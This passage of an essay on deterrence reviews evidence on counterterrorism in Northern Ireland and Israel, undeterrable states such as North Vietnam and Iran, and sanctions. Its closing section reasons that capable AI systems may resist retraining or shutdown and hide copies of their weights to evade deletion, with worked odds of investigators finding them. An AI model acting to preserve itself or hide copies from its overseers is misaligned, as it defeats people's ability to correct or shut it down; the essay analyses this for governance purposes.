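Motorman is the only success on the list, but the drop in violence has several possible explanations. The operation began on 31 July 1972, at the end of the deadliest month of the conflict, so some decline was likely anyway. Ten days earlier, IRA bombs had killed nine people in Belfast, and the movement had lost some support as a result. The troops also stayed in the areas they retook, which made it harder to move weapons and bombs. If this is why violence fell, Motorman worked through denial, which could have stopped even people who were not afraid of the soldiers.

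Whom the six measures hit does not fully explain their effects. The curfew affected thousands of people who had done nothing, and LaFree and colleagues found no clear change after it. The soldiers in Gibraltar killed only IRA members, and attacks rose afterwards. Loughall was just as selective, but the men who died there were armed and in the middle of an attack. Many Irish nationalists thought the soldiers in Gibraltar could have arrested the three IRA members instead of shooting them. People may care whether a punishment looks lawful as well as whether it hits the right person, but two incidents are far too few to establish this.

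*Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive?* reports a related analysis of 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups over the same years, in which five of six interventions increased the activity of at least one group. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, with six interventions and several groups, an increase has many chances to appear by luck.

*Counterterrorism killings and provisional IRA Bombings, 1970–1998* (2016) compares counterterrorism operations that killed only IRA members with those that also killed civilians. Killing only IRA members had little or no effect on later bombings. After operations that also killed civilians, the IRA planted more bombs and aimed more of them at civilians. But soldiers are more likely to kill bystanders when the fighting is heavy, and the IRA would probably have planted more bombs at those times anyway.

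### Demolishing attackers' homes

Nobody can punish a suicide attacker afterwards, so Israel has punished the household he leaves behind. In a *punitive demolition*, the army destroys or seals the home of an attacker or of someone it suspects of helping one. In a *precautionary demolition*, it destroys a house because of its location, such as beside a road that settlers use, regardless of who lives there. The moral objection to punishing relatives applies whatever the results are, but comparing the two kinds of demolition is useful because a family can avoid the first if none of its members takes part in attacks, and can do nothing to avoid the second.

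Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, studied the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. They used records of 628 punitive demolitions up to the end of 2005, 1,172 precautionary demolitions in 2004 and 2005, and the home towns of 150 suicide attackers. They tested whether the number of attackers from each of 16 districts changed in the month after a demolition, adjusting for lasting differences between districts and for how violent each year was. Without these adjustments, there was no sign that demolitions reduced attacks. In the crudest comparison, demolitions were associated with more attacks, because violent districts had more of both.

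With the adjustments, each extra punitive demolition was associated with about 6 per cent fewer attackers from the same district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was associated with 11.7 per cent fewer.

That is a small effect in absolute terms. The average district produced about 0.15 attackers a month, so the army would have to demolish over 100 houses, home to about 700 people, to prevent one attack. In the city of Nablus, which produced 30 attackers, it would have to demolish about 36. Even these figures may overstate the effect, because some attackers may only have delayed their attacks. The effect had faded by the second month.

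Demolitions in neighbouring districts had no significant effect either. If would-be attackers were weighing what their families stood to lose, we would expect an effect there too, because the policy applied everywhere and did not lapse after a month. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that walking past a ruined house every day humiliates people into inaction, which would not be deterrence in Beccaria's or Becker's sense. Israeli officials offered a third explanation, citing cases in which relatives learned of a planned attack and contacted the army to save their home. If this was common, the threat influenced the relatives and may never have changed the attackers' minds.

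Incapacitation could also explain the fall in attacks. If soldiers kill or arrest the rest of a cell on the day they demolish a house, attacks will stop until the movement forms a new cell. To test this, Benmelech and colleagues removed the 20 cases in which a demolition followed a suicide attack from the same town within a month, when the army was usually taking many other actions there. The correlation between demolitions and Palestinian deaths was 0.45 in those cases and 0.02 in the rest. With those cases removed, the estimated effect of demolitions was nearly as large as before.

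This is good evidence that killings do not explain the result, but weaker evidence about arrests, because the available figures on detentions were not broken down by district. The army demolished the homes of many people it had detained, and it may well have begun arresting the other members of a cell when it worked out a suspect's role in it.

The estimated effect of precautionary demolitions is larger but less certain. An increase of one standard deviation, about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 per cent more suicide attackers from the district. But this is statistically significant only when Benmelech and colleagues leave out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army demolished 619 houses between March and November 2004. Rafah had more than half of all the precautionary demolitions, so if they cause attacks, one would most expect to see the effect there. Rafah may have been different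 for a good reason, such as the fence that kept most people in Gaza from reaching Israel. The result also disappears when Benmelech and colleagues analyse individual towns instead of districts, and it is based on at most 28 attackers.

In the model of the choice, a penalty that falls on people whatever they do adds nothing to deterrence, but it doesn't increase attacks either. If the demolitions did increase attacks, they must have made people angrier or weakened some other threat. They could directly weaken the threat of demolition as a punishment for attacks, because a family whose house has already been destroyed can no longer be threatened with losing it.

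Curfews also confine everybody, and each extra day of curfew in a month was associated with about 6 per cent more attackers. These findings cover only suicide attacks, because the researchers did not know where the attackers came from in other cases. In early 2005, an Israeli army committee concluded that punitive demolitions did more harm than good, and the army largely stopped them for some years. Benmelech and colleagues think that politics explains why the suicide campaign began and ended much more than any of these measures does.

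### Rewarding people who refrain

Dugan and Chenoweth start from the half of Becker's calculation that governments tend to neglect. An offender compares the act with the alternative, so a state can also improve the alternative. If *g* is the value of a reward for refraining and *a* is the chance that the state will deliver it, the agent acts only when

*q* × *b* > (*p* − *r*) × *s* + *a* × *g*

This matters most where punishment has reached its limit, as it had with the rebel whose temptation was 150 when certain death was a loss of only 100. If the state offers her region something worth 80 to her, and she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that it will keep its word, her expected loss from attacking rises by 60 to 160, and she holds back. The offer deters her only if she would lose it by attacking, although an unconditional offer may still win over the neighbours who hide her.

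To see whether rewards work in practice, Dugan and Chenoweth used software to identify Israel's actions towards Palestinians in 243,448 Reuters news stories from June 1987 to December 2004. The actions ranged from raids and arrests to allowing telephone lines in refugee camps. The researchers scored each one from 1 (full concessions) to 7 (deadly force) and compared the monthly totals with 1,208 Palestinian attacks.

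Repressive actions never led to fewer attacks in any of the three periods studied, and sometimes led to more. During the first uprising and the Oslo peace process that followed, a few conciliatory actions also led to more attacks, but attacks fell as the number of such actions grew. During the second uprising, more conciliatory actions led to fewer attacks throughout. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which publicises criminological research, the results were strongest for actions that affected the general Palestinian population.

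Spoiling, a strategy Kydd and Walter describe, might explain the early rise. *Spoilers* attack during peace efforts to convince the other side that the moderates are too weak or dishonest to keep a bargain. A small first concession gives them a peace effort to disrupt. A government that abandons conciliation after a month because bombings have increased may therefore be stopping at the worst point.

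The data leave out 1993, the year of the first Oslo agreement, because the records for that year went missing, and nobody had identified the attackers in 30 per cent of cases. A larger worry is that a government may make concessions when it already expects attacks to fall. Dugan and Chenoweth's method allows for the influence of attacks on Israeli policy, but a minister may know from his intelligence service that a lull is coming, and a count of past attacks would not show that.

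I think Dugan and Chenoweth's result and the one on punitive demolitions could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Dugan and Chenoweth add up all kinds of repression across the whole territory and count all kinds of attack, so a small fall in suicide attacks from one district for one month would hardly show. If curfews increase attacks while punitive demolitions slightly reduce them, repression as a whole can easily appear to have no effect or even to increase attacks.

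### Killing leaders

Research on killing the leaders of armed groups has produced conflicting results. Benmelech and colleagues found no significant effect on suicide attacks. They cite a study by Kaplan and colleagues (2005) in which suicide attacks rose after Israel's killings and fell after its arrests, and one by Johnston and Sarbahi in which American drone strikes on senior al-Qaida figures in Pakistan were associated with less terrorism.

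Studies of many groups also disagree. Jenna Jordan looked at 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in *When Heads Roll* (2009) and concluded that removing leaders rarely destroys a group and can be counterproductive against old, large or religious ones. Bryan Price followed 207 groups in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) and found that those that lost a leader were more likely to end. Patrick Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove leaders in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) and found that insurgent attacks were more likely to decline after the successful ones.

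Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. A group can survive for decades and still carry out fewer attacks, so Jordan and Johnston could both be right. The effect of losing a leader also depends on the group's age. In Price's data, losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end, but the effect was half as large by the time a group was ten years old and gone after about twenty. A young group may depend more on its leader because it lacks an older group's deputies and rules for replacing him.

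The effect of killing a leader also depends on who he was and who died with him. Judging by the stock market, Israeli investors expected more violence after Israel killed a political leader and less after it killed a military one. Operations that kill bystanders cause anger that successful operations may avoid.

The results also depend on what is compared. Israel used targeted killings as a last resort, in especially violent periods and in places it did not control, so comparing months with and without killings makes them look less effective than they are. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts is better, because whether a bomb hits its target is partly luck. But we can't learn much about deterrence from it, because a leader who narrowly escapes a missile has as much reason to be frightened as his successor would have had if it had hit. The comparison mostly measures what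 a group loses when its leader is killed.

Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, asks governments to decide whether a targeted killing is meant to weaken a group or to send it a message. The two can look identical from outside. If the killing is a message, the group has to know what would make the killings stop. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, argues that killings can be used to compel change but not to preserve the status quo, and that confusing these aims may partly explain the mixed record of targeted killing. A leader who expects to be targeted whether or not he orders another bombing gains no safety by holding back, like the fugitive who expects the police to shoot him anyway.

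### What research on ordinary crime can add

Researchers have studied punishment for ordinary crime far more thoroughly than punishment for committed violence. Even so, when a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of death penalty studies in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), it judged them uninformative about whether executions reduce murder, increase it or make no difference.

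The committee had two main complaints about the studies. They left out the punishment a murderer would otherwise get, such as life in prison, although what matters is how much execution adds to it. They also made assumptions, without evidence, about how potential murderers judge their chances of being executed. Those chances are hard for anyone to judge, because American states had executed only about 15 per cent of the people they had sentenced to death since 1976.

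People on both sides of the argument about martyrs sometimes cite this review, but it reached no finding that either side could apply. Even a clear finding that executions deter murder would not show that they deter would-be martyrs, because it would concern people who mostly kill in anger or for gain and would rather live.

Daniel Nagin, who chaired the committee, found in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence. Beccaria held a similar view.

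Part of Nagin's explanation is that a visible police officer makes a crime less likely to succeed. This should also deter committed offenders, because it works by denial rather than by the threat of punishment. The rest of his explanation may not apply to them. A burglar avoids capture because he hates what follows it, but a hunger striker may find prison useful to the cause, and a suicide bomber expects to be dead. Harsher sentences may also fail to deter ordinary and committed offenders for different reasons. An extra ten years in prison means little to a burglar who hardly thinks about next month, while a committed nationalist may think about the distant future constantly but not value his own freedom very highly.

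There is some evidence that terrorism resembles ordinary crime more than this suggests. Sin cites Wolfowicz and colleagues (2023), who found that more arrests and convictions deterred terrorism in European Union member states but longer sentences did not. However, terrorism offences in Europe include raising money and spreading propaganda, and many people who do those things are not ready to die. Arrests also take people off the street, so terrorism may fall after arrests even if no one is deterred. The hijacking data, which separate offenders by motive, are evidence against the resemblance to ordinary crime.

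### Whom the punishment hits

The evidence that indiscriminate punishment backfires is stronger than the evidence that discriminate punishment works. In Northern Ireland, attacks rose after internment, curfews and operations in which civilians died. Benmelech and colleagues cite similar results for civilian deaths in Iraq and American bombing in Vietnam. The results are mixed for punishment that hits only the people responsible. Attacks fell slightly and briefly after punitive demolitions, killing IRA members had no effect, and attacks rose after Gibraltar.

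The best-known exception, Jason Lyall (2009), is also one of the better-designed studies. It compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that had not been shelled. The soldiers fired more or less at random, so they were probably not choosing villages where attacks were about to decline anyway. Over the next three months, insurgent attacks from the shelled villages dropped by about 24 per cent relative to the others.

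Deterrence in the usual sense can hardly explain this, because villagers could not protect themselves by behaving well. The shells may have killed or scattered the insurgents, or turned villagers against them for bringing the war there. Three months may also be too short to detect a later increase in violence. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Karen Rasler's 1996 study of the Iranian revolution, in which repression reduced protest at first but increased it later.

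Discriminate punishment may also seem more effective than it is. To demolish the right house, an army needs informers and enough control of the town to send in bulldozers, and both also help it prevent attacks. Governments that punish selectively may therefore suffer fewer attacks partly because they can find the attackers.

### Separating fear from removal

Testing whether a punishment deters requires changing the punishment people expect without changing how many of them are free to offend. Italy did this by accident in 2006, when it released thousands of prisoners early to relieve overcrowding. Anyone released who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two burglars with the same sentence could leave prison on the same day, one facing two extra months if he reoffended and the other thirty, only because they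 had entered prison at different times.

Francesco Drago and colleagues (2009) studied prisoners freed early under Italy's 2006 collective pardon, who faced serving the rest of their old sentence if they reoffended. Each extra month of threatened prison cut the chance of reoffending by about 1.3 per cent. Incapacitation could not explain this difference because all of them were free, and the result suggests that severity can matter more than Nagin's summary implies. The pardon excluded people convicted of terrorism. A government could test the effect on committed offenders by releasing militants on the same terms at the end of a conflict, then comparing how many returned to violence among those with two months left to serve and those with thirty.

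Researchers could test whether demolishing suicide attackers' homes reduces violence by comparing neighbourhoods where the house has been demolished with those where the demolition is delayed. They would include only cases in which the attacker was dead, the police had finished their arrests, and the army had ordered the demolition. Families would wait from weeks to many months for a court to hear their appeal, depending largely on how busy the judges were. If fewer attackers came from the neighbourhoods where the house was already gone, arrests could not explain the difference. The researchers would need to count every kind of attack for several years, because a boy who sees a demolition at twelve may not be old enough to join an armed group until he is sixteen.

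## Can a state be indifferent to its own ruin?

A defiant government differs from a single would-be martyr, though commentators sometimes describe it as one. The ruin of a state can mean the death of its leaders, the fall of the regime, foreign conquest or the destruction of the population, and leaders may fear one of these much more than another. A president who wanted to bring destruction on his country would also need generals and technicians to help him, whereas a bomber can decide alone to die.

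People who call a state undeterrable may be claiming any of three things:

- Its leaders do not mind dying.
- Its leaders put a national or religious aim above the survival of the state.
- Its leaders expect to fall if they yield.

A president who would gladly die for his country may give up almost anything to save it. A leader who would let his country be destroyed for the faith may still protect himself in a deep bunker. A dictator who cares only about his own survival will defy an ultimatum if he thinks his officers would shoot him for accepting it.

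Beres (2020) calls an adversary irrational if it could accept a serious risk of annihilation for the sake of something else. This definition covers leaders who put an aim above the state's survival but not the dictator, although his defiance may look the same from abroad.

### Rulers who are afraid and still refuse

Suppose a great power tells a ruler to give up a weapons programme or be overthrown. He values the programme at 20 and would lose 100 by being overthrown. He thinks the chance of that is 0.6 if he keeps the programme and 0.5 if he gives it up, because the great power might attack anyway and his rivals would see that he was weak. The deterrent is the expected loss he would avoid by giving up the programme, which is only 10, so he keeps it. If a believable promise cut his risk after giving it up from 0.5 to 0.2, the deterrent would be 40 and he would give it up.

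This ruler is terrified of being overthrown. The threat fails because he lacks assurance that he would be safe if he yielded, and a more frightening threat may not help. If he thought his risk of being overthrown after yielding was 0.7, the deterrent would be −10, and the more he feared being overthrown, the more reason he would have to keep the weapons.

Libya shows how hard such promises are to keep. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a way to prepare Libya for invasion. Disarmament did not cause the uprising that brought Gaddafi down, but that may not reassure another ruler who is thinking of disarming, and no foreign power can promise him that his own people will spare him.

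### How much North Vietnam was willing to lose

In 1965 American officials expected to win in Vietnam by hurting the Communists until they reached a "breaking point". *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) argues that this was a reasonable mistake. The United States was not trying to overthrow the North Vietnamese government, so North Vietnam's leaders could have stopped fighting in the south, kept their own state and tried again later. Communist governments had accepted similar compromises in Korea in 1953 and in Indochina in 1954.

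The official American count of Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765. Mueller thought it was too high and preferred 500,000 to 600,000. The North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, had agreed to a figure of half a million when a journalist put it to him in 1969, with six years of war still to come. Mueller assumed that a population of 20 million stood behind the Communist side, and compared its losses with estimates for 100 international wars since 1816:

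| Country and war | Battle deaths as a percentage of prewar population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War | 5.6 |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4 |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4 |
| France, First World War | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese Communists | 2.5–3 |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7 |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4 |
| United States, Second World War | 0.3 |

Very few of the hundreds of countries in these wars lost even 2 per cent, and most of those that did were fighting in the world wars.

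The percentages are rough. *The War in Numbers* (2025) calls most statistics on the Vietnam War problematic, except those on American troops. Mueller's population figure of 20 million includes his guess at how many southerners sided with the north. As a share of all 30 million Vietnamese, the losses were 2 per cent or less. The figure for Japan is probably too low, since the Japanese government later counted about 2.3 million military deaths from 1937 to 1945, or around 3 per cent of the population. Mueller's claim that the Vietnamese Communists probably lost twice as large a share as Japan is therefore doubtful, but their losses were still very heavy for a country that could have stopped fighting and survived.

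Many North Vietnamese soldiers seem to have accepted that they would die. Some had tattoos saying "Born in the north to die in the south", and Konrad Kellen, who studied prisoners for RAND, described group sessions meant to remove the fear of death. This evidence about soldiers shows that the leaders in Hanoi put unification above hundreds of thousands of other people's lives, but not that they were indifferent to their own deaths. It also doesn't show that they would have sacrificed North Vietnam to win the south, because the United States never made them choose.

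### Unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains insurgent victories over great powers without assuming that anyone was indifferent to ruin. A great power can occupy the insurgents' country, but the insurgents cannot invade it in return. The war is total for the insurgents but only one concern among many for the great power, and the occupation unites people who would otherwise disagree. Even at their peak, American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the American population. The insurgents can therefore win without defeating the opposing army, by holding out until the great power's public and politicians turn against the war. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, but France still gave up within four years.

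If insurgents expect the other side to leave, they have a reason to keep fighting even when they would be willing to stop. Suppose Hanoi's leaders valued unification at 100 and counted ten more years of war as a loss of 60. They would fight on if they thought the chance of the Americans giving up first was greater than 0.6. Ho Chi Minh reportedly said that the Americans would kill ten of his men for every soldier they lost, but would tire first.

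American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars also depended on the chance of success. Norpoth (2012) found that public morale fell during both wars mainly because people stopped expecting to win, and that casualties had little effect.

Mueller thinks North Vietnam would have kept fighting even without signs of American weakness. He allows that its breaking point might have been only slightly higher, at 4 or 5 per cent of the population, or close to extermination. Replying to Mueller, the political scientist Richard Betts said that Hanoi saw the south as part of its own country, so unification may have been close to an absolute goal. He added that Hanoi "bent but never broke". It avoided large battles after its failed offensive of 1968, and it signed a peace agreement in January 1973 after heavy bombing. American force affected the timing of North Vietnam's pursuit of unification but apparently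 didn't make it give up that goal.

Being willing to suffer more than the enemy does not guarantee victory. Steven Rosen studied 40 international wars and found that when one side was stronger and the other more willing to bear losses, the stronger side won about 60 per cent of the time.

### Japan's surrender

By August 1945 Japan's leaders had accepted enormous losses. They had fought on after an American air raid on Tokyo in March killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. The army planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Allies would offer better terms.

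On 9 August, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the six men who directed the war met and split evenly over the terms of surrender. All six wanted to preserve the emperor's position. Three would surrender on that condition alone, while the other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. The emperor chose surrender with the single condition. Under the terms of the American reply, he would be subject to the Allied commander, and the Japanese people would decide their form of government. The reply neither promised to keep the throne nor abolished it, and the Japanese government accepted on 14 August.

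The war minister, Korechika Anami, had argued for holding out, but he signed the surrender and killed himself the next morning. A leader who is not afraid to die may still surrender his country, as Anami did because the emperor had told him to.

Historians disagree about what mattered most in Japan's decision to surrender. Robert Pape argued in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that the leaders gave in because they realised they could not defend the home islands, and that the bombing of cities had little effect on their decision. If he is right, denial worked on a government that punishment had failed to move. Other historians put more weight on the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. It is also unclear whether an earlier promise about the emperor would have shortened the war, since half of the council still wanted more than that in August.

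### Iran and the "martyr state"

The historian Bernard Lewis made the best-known recent argument that a government might welcome its own destruction. *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes* (Lewis, 2006) considers whether the fear of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, would restrain a nuclear-armed Iran. Lewis said that Iran's rulers had an apocalyptic worldview, and that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad and his followers believed the final struggle between good and evil had begun. He said mutual destruction is "an inducement" for people who think this way, a line Israel National News still quotes. On this view, *s* in the model would be negative for the whole government, as it was for the would-be martyr.

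Lewis suggested that Ahmadinejad might do something terrible on 22 August 2006, the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to heaven, though he called this far from certain. Nothing happened, but Iran was years away from having a nuclear weapon, as Rubin pointed out that week in *An offer Iran can't refuse*, so this proved little about what it would do with one.

A better objection is that Lewis focused on Ahmadinejad when the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, controlled foreign policy. The American Conservative's *Myth of the "Martyr State"* cites Mehdi Khalaji, who had studied theology in an Iranian seminary, for this point. The security analyst Andrew Grotto examined the martyr-state idea in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). Scoblete's *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (2013) quotes his conclusion that no government in history has deliberately followed a policy it knew would directly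 destroy it. This strong claim doesn't cover governments that run a serious risk of destruction while hoping to escape it. Governments often do this, and for a neighbour of a nuclear power that may be bad enough.

Iran's leaders sent many young volunteers to die in the war with Iraq and praised them as martyrs. But in 1988 the regime's founder, Ayatollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire that he compared to drinking poison. Earlier that year he had ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. Leaders who put a religious aim above the survival of the state would have put those duties first.

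### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran accepted a ceasefire after twelve days. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Khamenei on the first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire took effect in April, but Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* describes Iran rebuilding its missile bases in November.

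The evidence that Iran's leaders don't mind dying is still weak. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since taking office. War on the Rocks' *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, written by a former CIA analyst, attributes his absence to fear of another strike, though the wounds he suffered in the raid that killed his father may also explain it. The analyst thinks the leaders would die for the Islamic Republic if they had to, but are "not suicidal". Ali (2026), in *How is the Iranian regime still standing?*, reports that the authorities killed thousands of people to put down protests that began in December 2025, which suggests they badly want to stay in power.

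It is hard to say whether Iran's leaders put any aim above the state's survival. Moinian (2026), in *Washington's Four Wrong Assumptions About the Iran War*, says that Tehran has been cautious when its existence was at stake and has accepted compromises on its nuclear programme. But she also thinks Tehran sees itself as the leader of an "axis of resistance", and that greater firepower cannot change that. Iran is rebuilding missile bases while inflation reaches 89.8 per cent. A government devoted to a mission might do this, but so might one that expects another attack.

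The events since June 2025 are the most direct evidence of whether Iran's leaders expect to fall if they yield. The War on the Rocks analyst thinks they see themselves as "dead men walking", because they believe the United States and Israel will keep trying to kill them whatever they agree to. Both attacks came while Iran was negotiating with Washington. Ali Khamenei also chose restraint twice, in January 2020 after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani and again in June 2025, and hardliners have probably concluded that his caution got him killed. If so, the leaders think restraint is nearly as dangerous as defiance, so threats to kill them add very little deterrence.

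The analyst admits that much of this is inference, because Iran's leaders do not publish their private discussions. But in June 2026 Iran agreed to a short-lived memorandum, with its steps ordered so that Iran could test American intentions first. A government that wanted its own destruction would not have bothered with such a test.

The United States has also largely held back its threat to bomb Iran's water and electricity supplies. The threat could still deter Iran because such bombing would be worse than what the country already suffers. However, Iran has said it would do the same to the Gulf Arab states.

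Better assurance might not be enough. Minval Politika's *Парадокс иранской мощи*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that the war deepened Iran's distrust of Washington and taught its rulers that violence wins concessions. If they now think closing the strait works, *q* has risen, and they may close it again even if they feel safe.

### Leaders who pretend to be reckless

A leader who wants to live can gain from seeming not to care whether he does. The historian Victor Davis Hanson suggested that a head of state who feigns madness, or convincingly announces a wish for the apocalypse, could escape some of the usual rules of deterrence. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* replied that few people seem to believe Iran's leaders have such a wish.

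A state could be worse off if other governments became convinced that it could not be deterred, because they would then have a reason to attack it before it had a nuclear weapon.

Richard Nixon tried something similar against North Vietnam. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, he wanted Hanoi to think he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert so that the Soviet Union, Hanoi's ally, would notice. Hanoi did not change its terms. Roseanne McManus compared many leaders in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) and found that a reputation for madness generally makes a leader worse at deterring others, though it may help in some crises. One possible reason is that a leader who seems mad can't easily assure others that he will leave them alone if they do what he wants.

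### Economic sanctions

Economic sanctions between states rarely threaten anyone's life, but they run into the same difficulty. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott studied 115 cases in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and counted 40, about a third, as successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape accepted only five of the 40, less than 5 per cent of the 115 cases. He thought that military force explained 18 of the others and that the target had never given in in eight more. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Felbermayr and colleagues, 2020) covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 and shows that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

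These counts probably understate how well threats of sanctions work, because a government that expects to give in may do so before anyone imposes them.

Whether sanctions succeed depends heavily on their aim. In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Barbara Oegg counted about half of the attempts to win modest policy changes as successes, but only about three in ten of those to change a regime. Pape's explanation is nationalism, which makes even weak countries endure a lot of hardship before giving up territory or anything else they consider vital. Rulers can also pass most of the hardship on to their subjects. And if they are told to leave power, complying guarantees the loss they fear most, so they have a strong reason to hold out.

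In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its rulers could accept these limits without giving up power. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. The withdrawal made any later promise of relief harder to believe.

### Telling the two kinds of state apart

A state is undeterrable if its leaders would refuse an offer that they believed and that left both them and their country safe. Refusing an offer they think is a trap is much weaker evidence of this. In 1988, 2015 and 2025, Iran's government accepted terms it could survive, so its refusals since the second attack are better evidence of distrust than of a wish to die. North Vietnam is a stronger candidate, since it turned down several chances to keep its state and stop fighting. But its leaders may still have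 been deterrable, because nobody tested whether they would have given up the south to save the north.

An outside government cannot see whether the other side believes its promises, but it can make offers that require less trust. The United States could lift one sanction in return for one shipment of enriched uranium, then another for the next, so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. If Iran took the early steps and stopped only when asked to give up its last means of defence, fear would probably explain its refusal. If it refused a first step that required it to give up almost nothing and left it no more exposed, it would be more plausible that its leaders valued something above safety.

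Both mistakes are dangerous. If a great power attacks a frightened government because it thinks the government is suicidal, it will convince other frightened governments that yielding is unsafe. Concessions to a committed government may only give it time to prepare. Hanoi, for example, signed the peace agreement in January 1973, and its army took Saigon in April 1975.

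## Can sanctions govern capable AI systems?

A ruler may defy an ultimatum out of fear or out of commitment. A capable AI system might do so for both reasons, because it may care about something more than its own existence and may also expect its developers to switch it off however it behaves. In what follows, an AI system "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.

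### Survival as a means

The argument that AI systems will try to survive goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system would protect itself, guard its goal against changes and gather resources, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. Even without fearing death, it would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't find primes while it is off.

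Like the nationalist, the prime-finder yields only to threats that affect its cause. It would accept its own destruction more readily than a martyr does, provided the search for primes went on. If it finds 1,000 primes a year, it has no reason to object when its developers want to replace it with a model that finds 2,000. But it would have strong reason to object if they wanted to retrain it to write advertisements, even though the same computers would keep running.

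Copying makes a threat of death weaker still. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who has the file can run another copy. Deleting one of 100 running copies takes away about 1 per cent of the primes. Switching off all 100 but keeping the file is more like prison than execution, since someone may start the system again. Deletion is final only if every copy is deleted. If the system has hidden ten copies and investigators have an independent 0.9 chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all ten is about 0.35.

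Some goals give a system no reason to survive for long. A system whose only goal is to finish a report tonight loses nothing if its owner deletes it tomorrow. That makes it easy to switch off, but it also means no penalty due tomorrow can deter it.

### Agents with nothing to lose

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with employees and other people who act on someone else's behalf. They often know more than whoever hired them, and may not do what that person wants. The usual remedies are to reward good work, watch for bad work and enforce penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

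In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Suppose the quickest way is to sell counterfeit handbags. A human assistant might refuse for fear of a fine or prison. An AI agent does not by default want freedom or money of its own, so these penalties deter it no more than the judge's fine deterred the hermit.

A court might still influence the agent through its task. If the court can take $300,000 from the user's account before the deadline, the agent has a reason to avoid the fine, which would leave the user short of $1 million. A fine after the deadline gives it no reason to comply unless the user has told it to care about what happens later. Users who must pay these fines will probably give that instruction. This does not help when the user has vanished or wanted the crime committed.

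Developers could instead train the agent to want something a court can take away, but that desire would also give it a reason to resist shutdown when nobody is punishing it. Suppose they train it to place a value of 100 on another year of running. It would then lose 100 if it were shut down for fraud. But developers also shut down honest systems, for example to repair a fault, and an honest agent would lose 100 as well. If it thinks that hiding a copy of itself would give it a 0.3 chance of avoiding this loss, hiding the copy is worth 30 to it, whereas before the training it was worth nothing.

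### Building in obedience to the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a different solution. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that obey their owners even when the orders are illegal. Some of a crime boss's human henchmen will refuse orders or inform on him because they fear prison. An AI henchman has no such fear, and some buyers will prefer it for that reason. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The law would place duties directly on these agents without giving them the rights of a person. Agents for high-risk uses, especially in government, would have to pass a test of lawfulness before anyone could use them.

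An AI agent that valued obeying the law more than its own survival would resemble the believer who will not renounce her faith. Threats would fail against it too, but here that would be an advantage, because its owner could not make it forge his accounts by threatening to delete it. Developers who trained an agent this way would be doing what Hobbes wanted the universities to do, which was to teach people their civil duties. In theory, this approach has few problems.

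Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal half of the plan is practical. Spanish investment funds and English unit trusts are not legal persons, but they hold their own assets and can face legal penalties. An AI agent could have a similar fund, perhaps a reserve of money for computing, from which a court could collect fines. Regulators could also withdraw the agent's licence to use computers. The fund could pay only what it held, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem would still arise for any larger harm.

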